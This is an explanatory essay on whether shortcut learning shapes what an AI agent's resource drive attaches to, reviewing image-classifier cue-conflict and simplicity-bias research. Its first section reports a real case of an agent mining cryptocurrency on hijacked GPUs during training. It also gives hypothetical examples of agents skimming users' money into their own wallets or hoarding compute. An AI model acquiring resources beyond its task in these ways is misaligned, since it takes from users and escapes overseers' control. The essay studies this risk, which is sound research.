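# Does shortcut learning predict what an AI's drive for resources attaches to?

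## What is the prediction, and why might an AI have a drive for resources?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task using an easy cue that works on their training data, instead of the property their trainers intended. For example, a network that labels photographs of cows may respond to the grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives this example and groups many such failures under one name. Most of the evidence concerns systems that classify images or text, but other AI systems run programs, place orders and spend money. Training may leave such an agent with a resource drive, a learned disposition to acquire some resource even when it doesn't serve the task. If shortcut learning also affects what agents pursue, the drive would respond to what money or tools look like, and the agent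 would not pursue a new kind of money that looked different.

Suppose developers train an agent on office jobs, such as renting servers or booking freight. The agent starts each job with an empty account, so it first has to earn dollars through small paid errands. It receives its reward later, when it completes the job. After training, the agent works on a platform that pays in a newly issued token. The token has a different name, symbol and balance format, but it buys the same servers and freight at the same prices. Will the agent gather tokens the way it gathered dollars?

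Dollars and tokens have the same role, in that their holder can exchange them for the same things. They differ in appearance, meaning whatever a network can read directly from its input (colour, shape or texture in an image; name, symbol or format in text). Nothing like the token occurred in training, so the platform puts the agent out of distribution, meaning in conditions that differ from those of its training.

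### How training could produce a resource drive

The agent learns by reinforcement learning. It acts, a program or a human judge gives the outcome a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that whatever the agent did before a high score becomes more likely in similar situations. No part of this procedure checks why the agent acted as it did. If the agent ran an errand that paid forty dollars before it finished booking freight, training makes both the errand and the booking more likely.

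David Udell's 2022 overview *Shard Theory*, which describes a research programme on how reinforcement shapes values, gives the example of a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar activates inborn reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the computations that were active just before. One of these fires when a bright red disk fills the centre of the visual field. The next time a red lollipop comes into view, it fires again and the baby reaches out. He needs only a detector for red disks, not an idea of sweetness. Udell thought the programme as a whole would probably not succeed, so the example is best used to illustrate how an object's appearance could come to trigger pursuit of it, not as evidence that it does.

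Whether the baby wants the lollipop for itself is a separate question. An agent pursues a thing instrumentally when it seeks the thing because a plan needs it, and intrinsically when it would seek the thing whether or not any plan did. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the dollar case, one could give the agent a job whose costs the client has already covered. An agent that pursues money only instrumentally would skip the paid errands, while an agent with a resource drive would still run some of them.

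The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek resources is instrumental convergence. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued that money, tools and influence help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue them as means to their ends. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this argument conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that agents will therefore pursue it. He points out that money would help with much that he wants, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea is partly true, but grants that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power, so the thesis doesn't predict what the agent will choose.

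An agent that plans and knows what tokens can buy will earn them when its plan requires a purchase, so it isn't puzzling that it pursues tokens. The prediction about appearance applies only if an AI pursues some resources for their own sake.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in November 2024 that an AI's drive for resources may be partly intrinsic, rather than only a means to finishing tasks. He expects developers to set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own. Many tasks involve gaining some power, broadly defined to include money and computing capacity, so training will repeatedly reinforce gaining it. An agent that gains power only to complete its task acts the same way in training as one that also values power for its own sake, so the reward may strengthen either motive. Turner sees a decent chance that training will produce intrinsic pursuit of power, though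 critics dispute that this would differ from instrumental pursuit. In his hypothetical examples, an agent that makes money online for its user skims a little into its own Bitcoin wallet, or an agent reserves more computing time than an experiment needs, just in case.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, starting from the rule of thumb that, other things equal, a network is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Training on a wider range of tasks breaks most accidental correlations, but the one between reward and acquiring resources may survive because so many real tasks require resources.

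A drive for resources could also come from the reward. Developers often have people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour and then fit a reward function to their choices. Marklund and colleagues observe that people look ahead when they compare, and favour the stretch that ends with good prospects. Standard methods assume that the choice depends only on what happened within the stretches. For comparisons of single steps and unlimited data, they prove that the fitted reward equals the value of a state (what the person expects to follow from it) up to a constant. The agent would then be rewarded for having money as if money were good in itself.

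Even a small error of this kind can matter. In their three-state example, an agent waits in a common state, crosses a stepping stone with a reward of −1, collects a large reward and returns to a long wait. Suppose the large reward is 100 and the wait lasts about a hundred steps. Repeating this cycle then earns about 1 per step. If the fitted reward wrongly assigns 5 to the stepping stone, an agent that stays there earns 5 per step under the fitted reward but does as badly as possible under the true one. The example depends on the large reward being rare and the agent being able to stay on the stepping stone, and a bank balance fits the description of such a stepping stone fairly well.

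Thorstad allows that a simple agent may come to want something that is only a means to its reward. For example, one agent that was trained with rewards for opening chests learned to collect keys and neglect the chests. He thinks this is much less likely in a language model with broad training, and reports that when he proposed collecting keys to GPT-4o, the model explained what was wrong with that strategy. The reply shows that the model understood the game, but it is weaker evidence about what further training would make the model do. As Ngo and colleagues stress, the training algorithm selects a network's goals for low training loss and simplicity, whatever the network understands about its developers' wishes.

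Actual cases are few and hard to interpret. Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), reported that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba caught its agent, ROME, trying to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the team first took the alarms for an ordinary security incident, then matched the firewall's timestamps to episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent did pursue a resource, but it may have done so to serve some plan rather than because it valued the resource intrinsically.

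Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, give some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning pushes steadily in this direction. They gave the same 76 prompts to one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen points in its training, and had another model judge whether each answer contained power-seeking reasoning, such as evading shutdown or making copies of itself. The share of such answers was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after a round of training on preferences. It peaked at 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8% in the finished model. These results bear only loosely on a drive for dollars, because none of the benchmark's six categories is about earning or hoarding. Also, at the peak, a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers. Finally, Turner's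 argument is about tasks in which acquiring things helps, but the model was rewarded for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, where acquiring things seldom helps.

### The six steps

Suppose, then, that training does sometimes produce a resource drive. Turner's argument leaves open which feature of the resource sets it off. That feature is the drive's attachment, and shortcut learning suggests what it will be:

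1. Training reinforces acquiring a resource.
2. Some feature of the resource comes to trigger the pursuit.
3. Among features that predict reward, networks favour the one that is easiest to extract.
4. Appearance is easier to extract than role.
5. So appearance triggers the pursuit.
6. A new currency lacks that appearance, and the agent does not pursue it.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates step 3. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted the training pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved. Location was a shortcut feature, one that is easy to extract and works on the training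 data but fails when conditions change. Shape was the core feature, the one the trainers meant the network to use.

Location and shape had the same predictivity in those pictures, since each indicated the right label every time, but they differed in availability, the ease with which that network could extract them. Similarly, every dollar balance the agent met in training both carried a dollar sign and bought things, so the rewards could not favour one feature over the other, and according to step 3 availability decides between them. (The parallel is not exact, because the trainers of the office agent intended no drive at all, and role is the core feature only in the sense that it made dollars worth earning.) Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the goals agents learn by mistake will tend to be easier to learn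 than the intended ones, either because they involve simpler features or because the agent attains them more often.

Step 4 looks to me like the least secure of the six.

What is easy to extract depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, could not have sorted the stars from the moons by location because of its design. For a network with no earlier training, the dollar sign is one mark on a page, whereas purchasing power shows only in what happens after a purchase, so the step is plausible. But a language model has trained on a great deal of text about prices, wages and exchange rates before its first errand, so the role of money may be as easy for it to extract as the symbol.

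Step 5 also assumes that the drive attaches to only one thing. According to Udell, a simple learner picks up every proxy that it can represent and that brings in some extra reward. The symbol and purchasing power might then both trigger the drive, and the token would trigger it weakly rather than not at all.

### Failing to recognise the token, and not wanting it

An agent might leave the token alone for two reasons. It may not recognize the token as money, in which case telling it that the token buys servers could be enough to make it start collecting. Or, in the case the prediction is about, it may know the exchange rate and spend tokens competently whenever a job requires them, but habitually gather a surplus only of dollars.

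Researchers draw the same line between capability failures and goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, out of distribution, a goal its trainers did not intend. In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must still be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new setting, so an agent that cannot tell what a token is does not qualify.

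Ngo and colleagues show why the distinction matters with an agent that plans using two learned components. A transition model predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model scores the predicted results. If the transition model lacks the fact that tokens buy servers, learning more about the world fixes the fault. If the reward model gives dollars a high score and tokens zero, a better transition model only makes the agent better at getting dollars. In Udell's account, the two faults can overlap. A drive can respond only to what the network represents, but part of a network may have its own feature detectors. The agent's general picture of the world could then include the token's value while the detector that triggers the drive still responds only to dollar signs.

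The two are often hard to separate in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that a wrong goal may lead to failures of capability, and that nobody can yet show conclusively that a system in one of the published examples learned the goal its behaviour suggests. For the token, a reasonable check would be to give the agent one job that it can pay for only in tokens and another that needs no money. If it earns tokens for the first job, it recognises them. If it then stockpiles dollars but no tokens during the second, it lacks a drive for tokens.

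Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims that need different tests. For step 1, experimenters can look for agents that gather a resource when the task has no use for it. For step 2, they can change one feature of the resource at a time and see when the agent stops pursuing it. Testing step 3 requires networks trained on features that are equally predictive but differ in availability. Testing step 4 requires measuring how readily a particular network extracts role compared with appearance. Steps 5 and 6 are inferences from the others, but experimenters can test them directly with a cue conflict, in which two features that always occurred together in training point to different answers. The token provides half of such a test because it has the role of dollars without their appearance. The other half would be a defunct account whose page still shows a dollar balance that no seller will accept. An agent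 whose drive had attached to appearance would pass up the tokens and keep paying into the defunct account.

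## Do image classifiers really go by surface appearance?

Cue-conflict tests come from experimental psychology. They became widely known in machine learning after Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used photographs to test whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape, as many researchers then believed, or by texture. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

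Each test image combined a picture of an object on a white background, such as a cat, with a picture of a texture, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. A style-transfer algorithm repainted the object picture with the surface patterns of the texture picture, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four networks in the main comparison had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The resulting score, called shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

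People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that most later studies also use, had a shape bias of 22.1%, and its top answer for the cat in elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

Classifiers may rely on texture partly because it was enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an outline. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its five best guesses included the right label 70% of the time. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue to the label. The patch network scored only 10% on these pictures, while an unmodified ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81%. So the same architecture could learn to favour either texture or shape, depending on its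 training data.

### Where the texture bias comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape or texture is easier to learn. They trained networks on ambiguous images, once with the shape as the correct answer and once with the texture. Their cleanest images were large letters built out of small copies of another letter, so that shape and texture were both letters and differed only in scale. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet, the older of the two networks, needed less data and less training to learn the large letter than the small one. If texture were simply easier for convolutional networks to learn, the small letters should have been easier.

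Much of the bias came from how researchers prepare training images. They usually show the network a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it. A crop from a cat's flank keeps the fur and loses the outline, which makes shape a less reliable guide to the label. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% when the crops came from the centre instead. Hermann and colleagues also tried distorting the colours, adding blur and noise, and using crops that kept at least 64% of the picture. Together with stronger distortions and longer training, these changes raised the shape bias to 62.2%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so the texture-biased network was better at the task it was trained for.

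Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then trained a simple classifier on top of several pretrained networks, some of them convolutional networks and others transformers (a newer architecture that compares all the patches of an image with one another). When texture and object conflicted, the classifier followed the texture on 5% of images if the two had matched only at chance in training, 29% if they had matched 75% of the time, and 86% if they had always matched.

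Early training with an unreliable texture did little to stop networks from relying on texture later. Networks that Park and colleagues trained in full on such data followed texture on 7% of conflicting images. After one more pass through data in which texture predicted the label well, they followed it on 83%. If drives behave the same way, what a resource drive attaches to would depend heavily on the last stretch of training, and an agent that had handled many currencies early on could still end up with a drive for dollars.

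### Three faults in the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original test images favoured the conclusion people drew from them. They find three faults:

1. The textures contain more than texture. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline, so a boat painted with a "chair texture" also shows parts of chairs.
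2. The texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools evidence from the whole picture, so it receives more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's.
3. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

A separate experiment gives evidence of the second fault. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), researchers blanked out the texture around the object and left the outline intact. This raised the networks' shape-bias scores, although it added no information about shape. Training on stylised pictures had raised the scores by about as much, so part of that improvement may come from ignoring textured backgrounds rather than using shape better.

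The shape bias score doesn't show how accurate a network is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one which recognises 80% and 20%. Convolutional networks did have low accuracy on the original images, averaging 4% for shape and 21% for texture when Kim and colleagues allowed any ImageNet label as an answer. Kim and colleagues then built a cleaner set of images from categories that people can readily tell by shape alone (such as an hourglass) or by texture alone (such as a strawberry). On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on the new ones.

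### Preference under conflict and reliance

Burgert and colleagues also question what a conflict between cues can show. The network's answer shows its preference, meaning which cue wins, but not its reliance on a cue, meaning how much worse it does when that cue is missing. For example, a network might answer "elephant" for the cat in elephant skin and still recognise a cat well after someone smooths away its fur.

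A platform that pays only in tokens tests whether the office agent relies on dollars, while a screen that offers both tokens and the defunct dollar account tests which it prefers. The agent could choose the defunct dollars every time it is offered both and still gather tokens where no dollars are available.

To measure reliance on each cue, Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They disrupted global shape (the overall outline) by cutting each photograph into 9 squares and shuffling them. Using 36 squares also disrupted local shape (parts such as an ear or a wheel). They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from a list of written category names with an extra button for unclear images. The table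 shows the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
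| MobileNetV3 (small convolutional network) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 does far worse without local shape than without texture. With a better training recipe, the same architecture keeps more than twice as much of its performance without local shape, though the newer MobileNetV3 did not improve. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, comes closest to people.

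The gap between 80% and 28% overstates the difference between the cues. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 squares leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges between the squares, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. A fairer comparison is with people, who saw the same altered pictures. The standard ResNet-50 falls 18 percentage points behind them when texture is reduced and 49 points behind when local shape is disrupted. This is good evidence against a special dependence on texture. Part of the 2018 finding still holds, because the network does not depend heavily on the whole shape. It keeps 83% of its accuracy when the outline is in nine pieces.

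The features that classifiers rely on also vary by field. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images. Losing shape information reduced accuracy most on everyday photographs. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, which helps to identify stained tissue and skin conditions, though the results varied between datasets. Classifiers of aerial images depended most on texture, probably because categories such as fields and housing are patterns rather than objects with an outline.

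A network may rely on other features even when texture is the most informative one. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images including tissue scans, fabrics and types of ground. Fine patterns were the best predictor of an image's category, but the networks based most of their decisions on a few coarse components, such as shading and camera effects. Removing those components from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%. The researchers suggest that the coarse components are easier to learn because they are few and simple. Relying on them is a shortcut in the same sense as the texture bias, but towards coarse background features and away from fine texture.

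### Models that combine vision and language

An AI agent that works through a screen would probably use a vision-language model, which joins an image-processing network to a language model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct scores for such models. On the original cue-conflict images, most of the models tested had a shape bias between 52.9% and 73.8% when choosing from a list of categories, far above ResNet-50 but well below people. One model's shape bias was 49% when it was told to attend to texture and 72% when it was told to attend to shape. People are also hard to steer with instructions, and their shape bias fell only to about 70% when experimenters told them to ignore shape.

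The faults of the old images also affect these figures, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. On their cleaner images, Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so a model can develop a preference for shape without learning from language.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested current open models (Qwen3.5 to 3.8, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4) on seven sets of two or three conflicting cues, though not on shape against texture. The models differed in which cues they favored. When a written word contradicted the pictured object, for example, one Gemma model went with the object 93% of the time, one InternVL model 57%, and Qwen3.5 models of different sizes between 29% and 97%, compared with 68% for people. A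 simple instruction could make the models follow the word in more than 98% of cases, but instructions to use the coarse or the fine detail of a blended image shifted their answers by only 7 to 15 percentage points. Several of the cues that the models struggled to follow when instructed were also hard to recover from the visual information that reaches the language model, which suggests that an instruction can't make a model use a feature it barely represents.

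The case of a new currency is closer to how these models apply a new name to other objects. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude made-up categories, such as a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and then asked which name fit a yellow cube. The models tended to go by shape rather than colour, usually more strongly for pictures than for written descriptions. In descriptions, they gave more weight to whichever feature was mentioned first.

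Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five models an object with an invented name and then gradually altered it. Like people, the models were less likely to keep using the name after a change of shape than after a change of texture, but they still applied it to altered objects that people no longer called by that name. If a drive for resources spread to new objects the way a name does, the agent might well ignore an unfamiliar token, and it would also pursue things that merely looked like dollars.

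### Learning a feature and using it

A network that relies on the wrong feature may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it but given it little weight. Researchers have distinguished these cases using Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds from one photo collection with backgrounds from another. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. This correlation is spurious because the background does not make a bird a waterbird.

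Average accuracy can hide how much a network depends on such a background. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a standard network as their baseline in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. It recognised 95% of landbirds over land but only 13% of waterbirds over land. Passing its visual features through part of a language model raised the figure for waterbirds over land to only 20%.

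Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked at what a ResNet-50 had learned from these pictures. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%. When they replaced the scenery with plain grey, its worst accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without scenery. They then trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst accuracy was 38.4% with scenery and 94% without. Both networks had learned to tell the birds apart, but the scenery overrode what they had learned.

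The last layer of a classifier takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, on a small set of pictures in which the background gave no clue to the bird. This method matched or beat the best existing ones on standard tests of spurious correlation, and it also reduced reliance on texture in networks trained on ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues had found something similar in their texture-biased ResNet-50. A simple classifier could identify the shape in a cue-conflict image 66% of the time using the activity in one of the network's late layers, compared with about 6% by guessing.

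But a network does not always learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also stacked two pictures, with an easy one (a handwritten 0 or 1) above a harder one that defined the category. When the easy picture predicted the label perfectly, the network misclassified every mismatched stack in the worst group. If the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, they could still recover its category from the network's last features. With photographs of cars and trucks, where the two halves differed most in difficulty, this was much less reliable unless the training data included some mismatches.

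The office agent's dollars resemble that last case, since their symbol always came with their purchasing power and is presumably far easier to learn. An agent trained from scratch might therefore never learn the role of money from its rewards. But the bird classifiers had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, and this may be why one of them could tell the birds apart even when the background had always matched the bird in its later training. A language model likewise starts out knowing about money, though its drive might still not depend on that knowledge. If a drive can be adjusted like a classifier's last layer, a few errands in which the symbol and the purchasing power didn't occur together might change what it responds to.

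### What this does to step 3

How strongly networks prefer texture depends on cropping, the choice of images and the training recipe, and networks that classify fabrics neglect texture where it would help them most. So surface appearance is not always the easiest predictive feature to extract, as the 2018 experiment seemed to show it generally was. Step 3, which says that networks favour the easiest such feature, can still be right, since Şirin and colleagues' networks did settle on a few simple features at the expense of better ones. But it no longer comes with a ranking of features that can be applied to a new case. To predict what a drive for dollars attaches to, one would have to find out what that particular network extracts easily and how reliably each feature went with reward in its training.

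The classifier experiments are also limited because shape, texture, colour and background are all aspects of appearance, and better test images would not change that. A network with a perfect shape bias would label a toy key as a key, and its training would not have required it to find out whether the key opens a door. Even the most human-like shape-bias scores are therefore no evidence that a network would respond to what a thing can be used or exchanged for.

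## Why does a network use one predictive feature and not another?

The dollar sign and purchasing power predicted reward equally well in the office agent's training, so according to step 3, availability determines which one the network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested how availability trades off against predictivity, using artificial data in which they could set the two independently.

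### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Each example belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, so its sign can be used to guess the class. Predictivity is the probability that this guess is right. It grows with μ, from 0.85 when μ is about 1.04 to 0.9 when μ is about 1.28.

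The network receives a list of 100 numbers instead of the two hidden ones:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α is the feature's amplification. Doubling α_s makes the input change twice as much when the shortcut changes, but the shortcut predicts the class no better than before. Making a feature larger or repeating it has the same effect. The researchers also varied nesting by passing a feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input. More layers make the feature harder to recover.

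After training, they tested the network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, including many in which the two disagreed, and computed a score:

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

The sums run over the n test items, and ŷ is the network's answer. With answers coded as 0 or 1, a network that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, and one that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. Even the best possible classifier might use the shortcut a little, since it carries some information, so shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that classifier's reliance.

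When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the one with more amplification. They were still biased towards the shortcut when its predictivity was only 0.85, if its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. The formulas imply that the best classifier in that setting gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. A positive bias means the network uses the shortcut more than the best classifier does, though it may still use the core feature too.

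Deeper networks were more biased. The bias also depended on nonlinearity. Linear networks, whose units only pass on a weighted sum of their inputs, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero when their input is negative) was enough to produce a bias. When features were equally amplified, networks favoured the one with less nesting.

Image networks also relied more on features that took up more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours stood for the two features. An 18-layer network relied too much on the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even when the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably. In the Waterbirds pictures, enlarging the bird or deleting patches of scenery made networks rely more on the bird, although the scenery predicted the label as well as before. A dollar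 sign is small, but repeating it beside every price and balance amplifies it in the same sense.

### What the kernel analysis proves

Mathematicians can approximate how a very wide network learns by using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. Under this approximation, the network's answer for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training example. Hermann and colleagues used this approximation to study two-layer networks.

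A linear network provably has no bias towards the more amplified feature, whatever the amplifications are. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ, so it always favours the more amplified of two equally predictive features. By this rule, a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 is favoured over one with 0.9 once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. A feature with a predictivity of only 0.6 needs about five times the amplification of the 0.9 feature.

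These thresholds are far below the 64 in the experiment, but they give only the direction of the bias. The proof uses a simplified form of the kernel and assumes that examples of a class lie close together. Even with these simplifications, the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so it could be very small near the threshold.

The assumption that examples lie close together also hides another source of bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks whose training data form clusters of unequal size. When the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions and the network minimises squared error, the weight that it gives to a cluster's direction has the size

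πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. If v is zero, π cancels out and common clusters have no advantage. But if v and m are both 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. Even a linear network can therefore rely mostly on whatever is common in its training data. An agent that handled dollars on most errands and other currencies on a few might have a drive that responds mainly to dollars for this reason alone.

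### Simplicity bias

Some features are harder to use because the rule that connects them to the label is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by the number of straight pieces in the best boundary between the classes, using that feature alone. A simple feature needs only one piece, while a complex feature needs several because the classes alternate in bands along it.

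Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and as many as 249 complex ones. Each feature was enough on its own to predict every label, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling it reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex features made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one.

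In another experiment, networks relied on a simple feature that could give the right answer 95% of the time, even though each complex feature could give it 100% of the time. The networks got about 95% of new examples right. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed examples got them to use the complex features.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a less extreme trade-off. A single linear layer could read their easy feature, while their difficult feature depended on a combination of inputs, none of which was informative alone. The difficult feature had a predictivity of 0.9. Networks relied on it when the easy feature was weakly predictive, but relied on the easy feature when its predictivity was 0.8.

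They also found a way to predict which feature a network would use. Before training a network on images, they tested how well a linear classifier could identify colour, shape and texture from the network's internal activity. Colour was easiest to identify and texture hardest. When they then trained networks on images in which two of these features always agreed, the networks relied more on colour than shape, and more on shape than texture. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely more on texture than shape, so this order does not hold for every set of images. The less-used feature was sometimes harder to identify after training than before.

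All these features were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same extreme bias explains failures on real data. But the experiments show that a network can fail to use a perfectly predictive feature that it is able to learn. That is what step 3 of the argument requires, as long as role is the harder feature for the agent in question.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) proposes an explanation of when a network would stop using a simple feature and switch to another. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of a rule and the information needed to correct the rule's mistakes. A simple shortcut has a short rule, but the information needed to correct it grows with the number of examples. With enough data, a longer rule that makes fewer mistakes gives a shorter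 total description. In the paper's experiments on partly synthetic data, networks changed features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

In this theory, more data favours a longer rule only if the shortcut makes mistakes in training that the longer rule would correct. The dollar sign made no mistakes in the office agent's training, so a million more errands paid in dollars would not favour purchasing power over the dollar sign.

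### How one feature suppresses another

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network uses, and gradient starvation is one mechanism that may explain why. A network learns from the gradient, which specifies how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Under the usual training objective for classifiers, an example contributes less to the gradient as the network assigns more probability to the right answer. If one feature is enough to make that probability high, little gradient remains for learning the others.

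Let m be the network's score in favour of the right answer. For two classes, each example contributes to training with strength 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.018 when m is 4. If a dollar-sign detector has raised m to 4 on every example, each example contributes about 1/28 as much as it did at the start, including to any detector for purchasing power that is beginning to form.

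Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. Learning the frequent feature slowed the learning of the rare one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the term more generally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in very wide networks when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. In a small example, neither longer training nor a different architecture or optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) restored the neglected feature.

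To prevent gradient starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues penalise large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that it stops learning from its examples. But Lim and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, a very strong penalty balances features the same way as training on squared error, which still favours common clusters. Starvation is therefore only part of the explanation.

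Gradient starvation, in which learning one feature weakens the training signal for others, is consistent with the results of Şirin and colleagues. Their networks learned from fine patterns once the researchers had removed the coarse ones.

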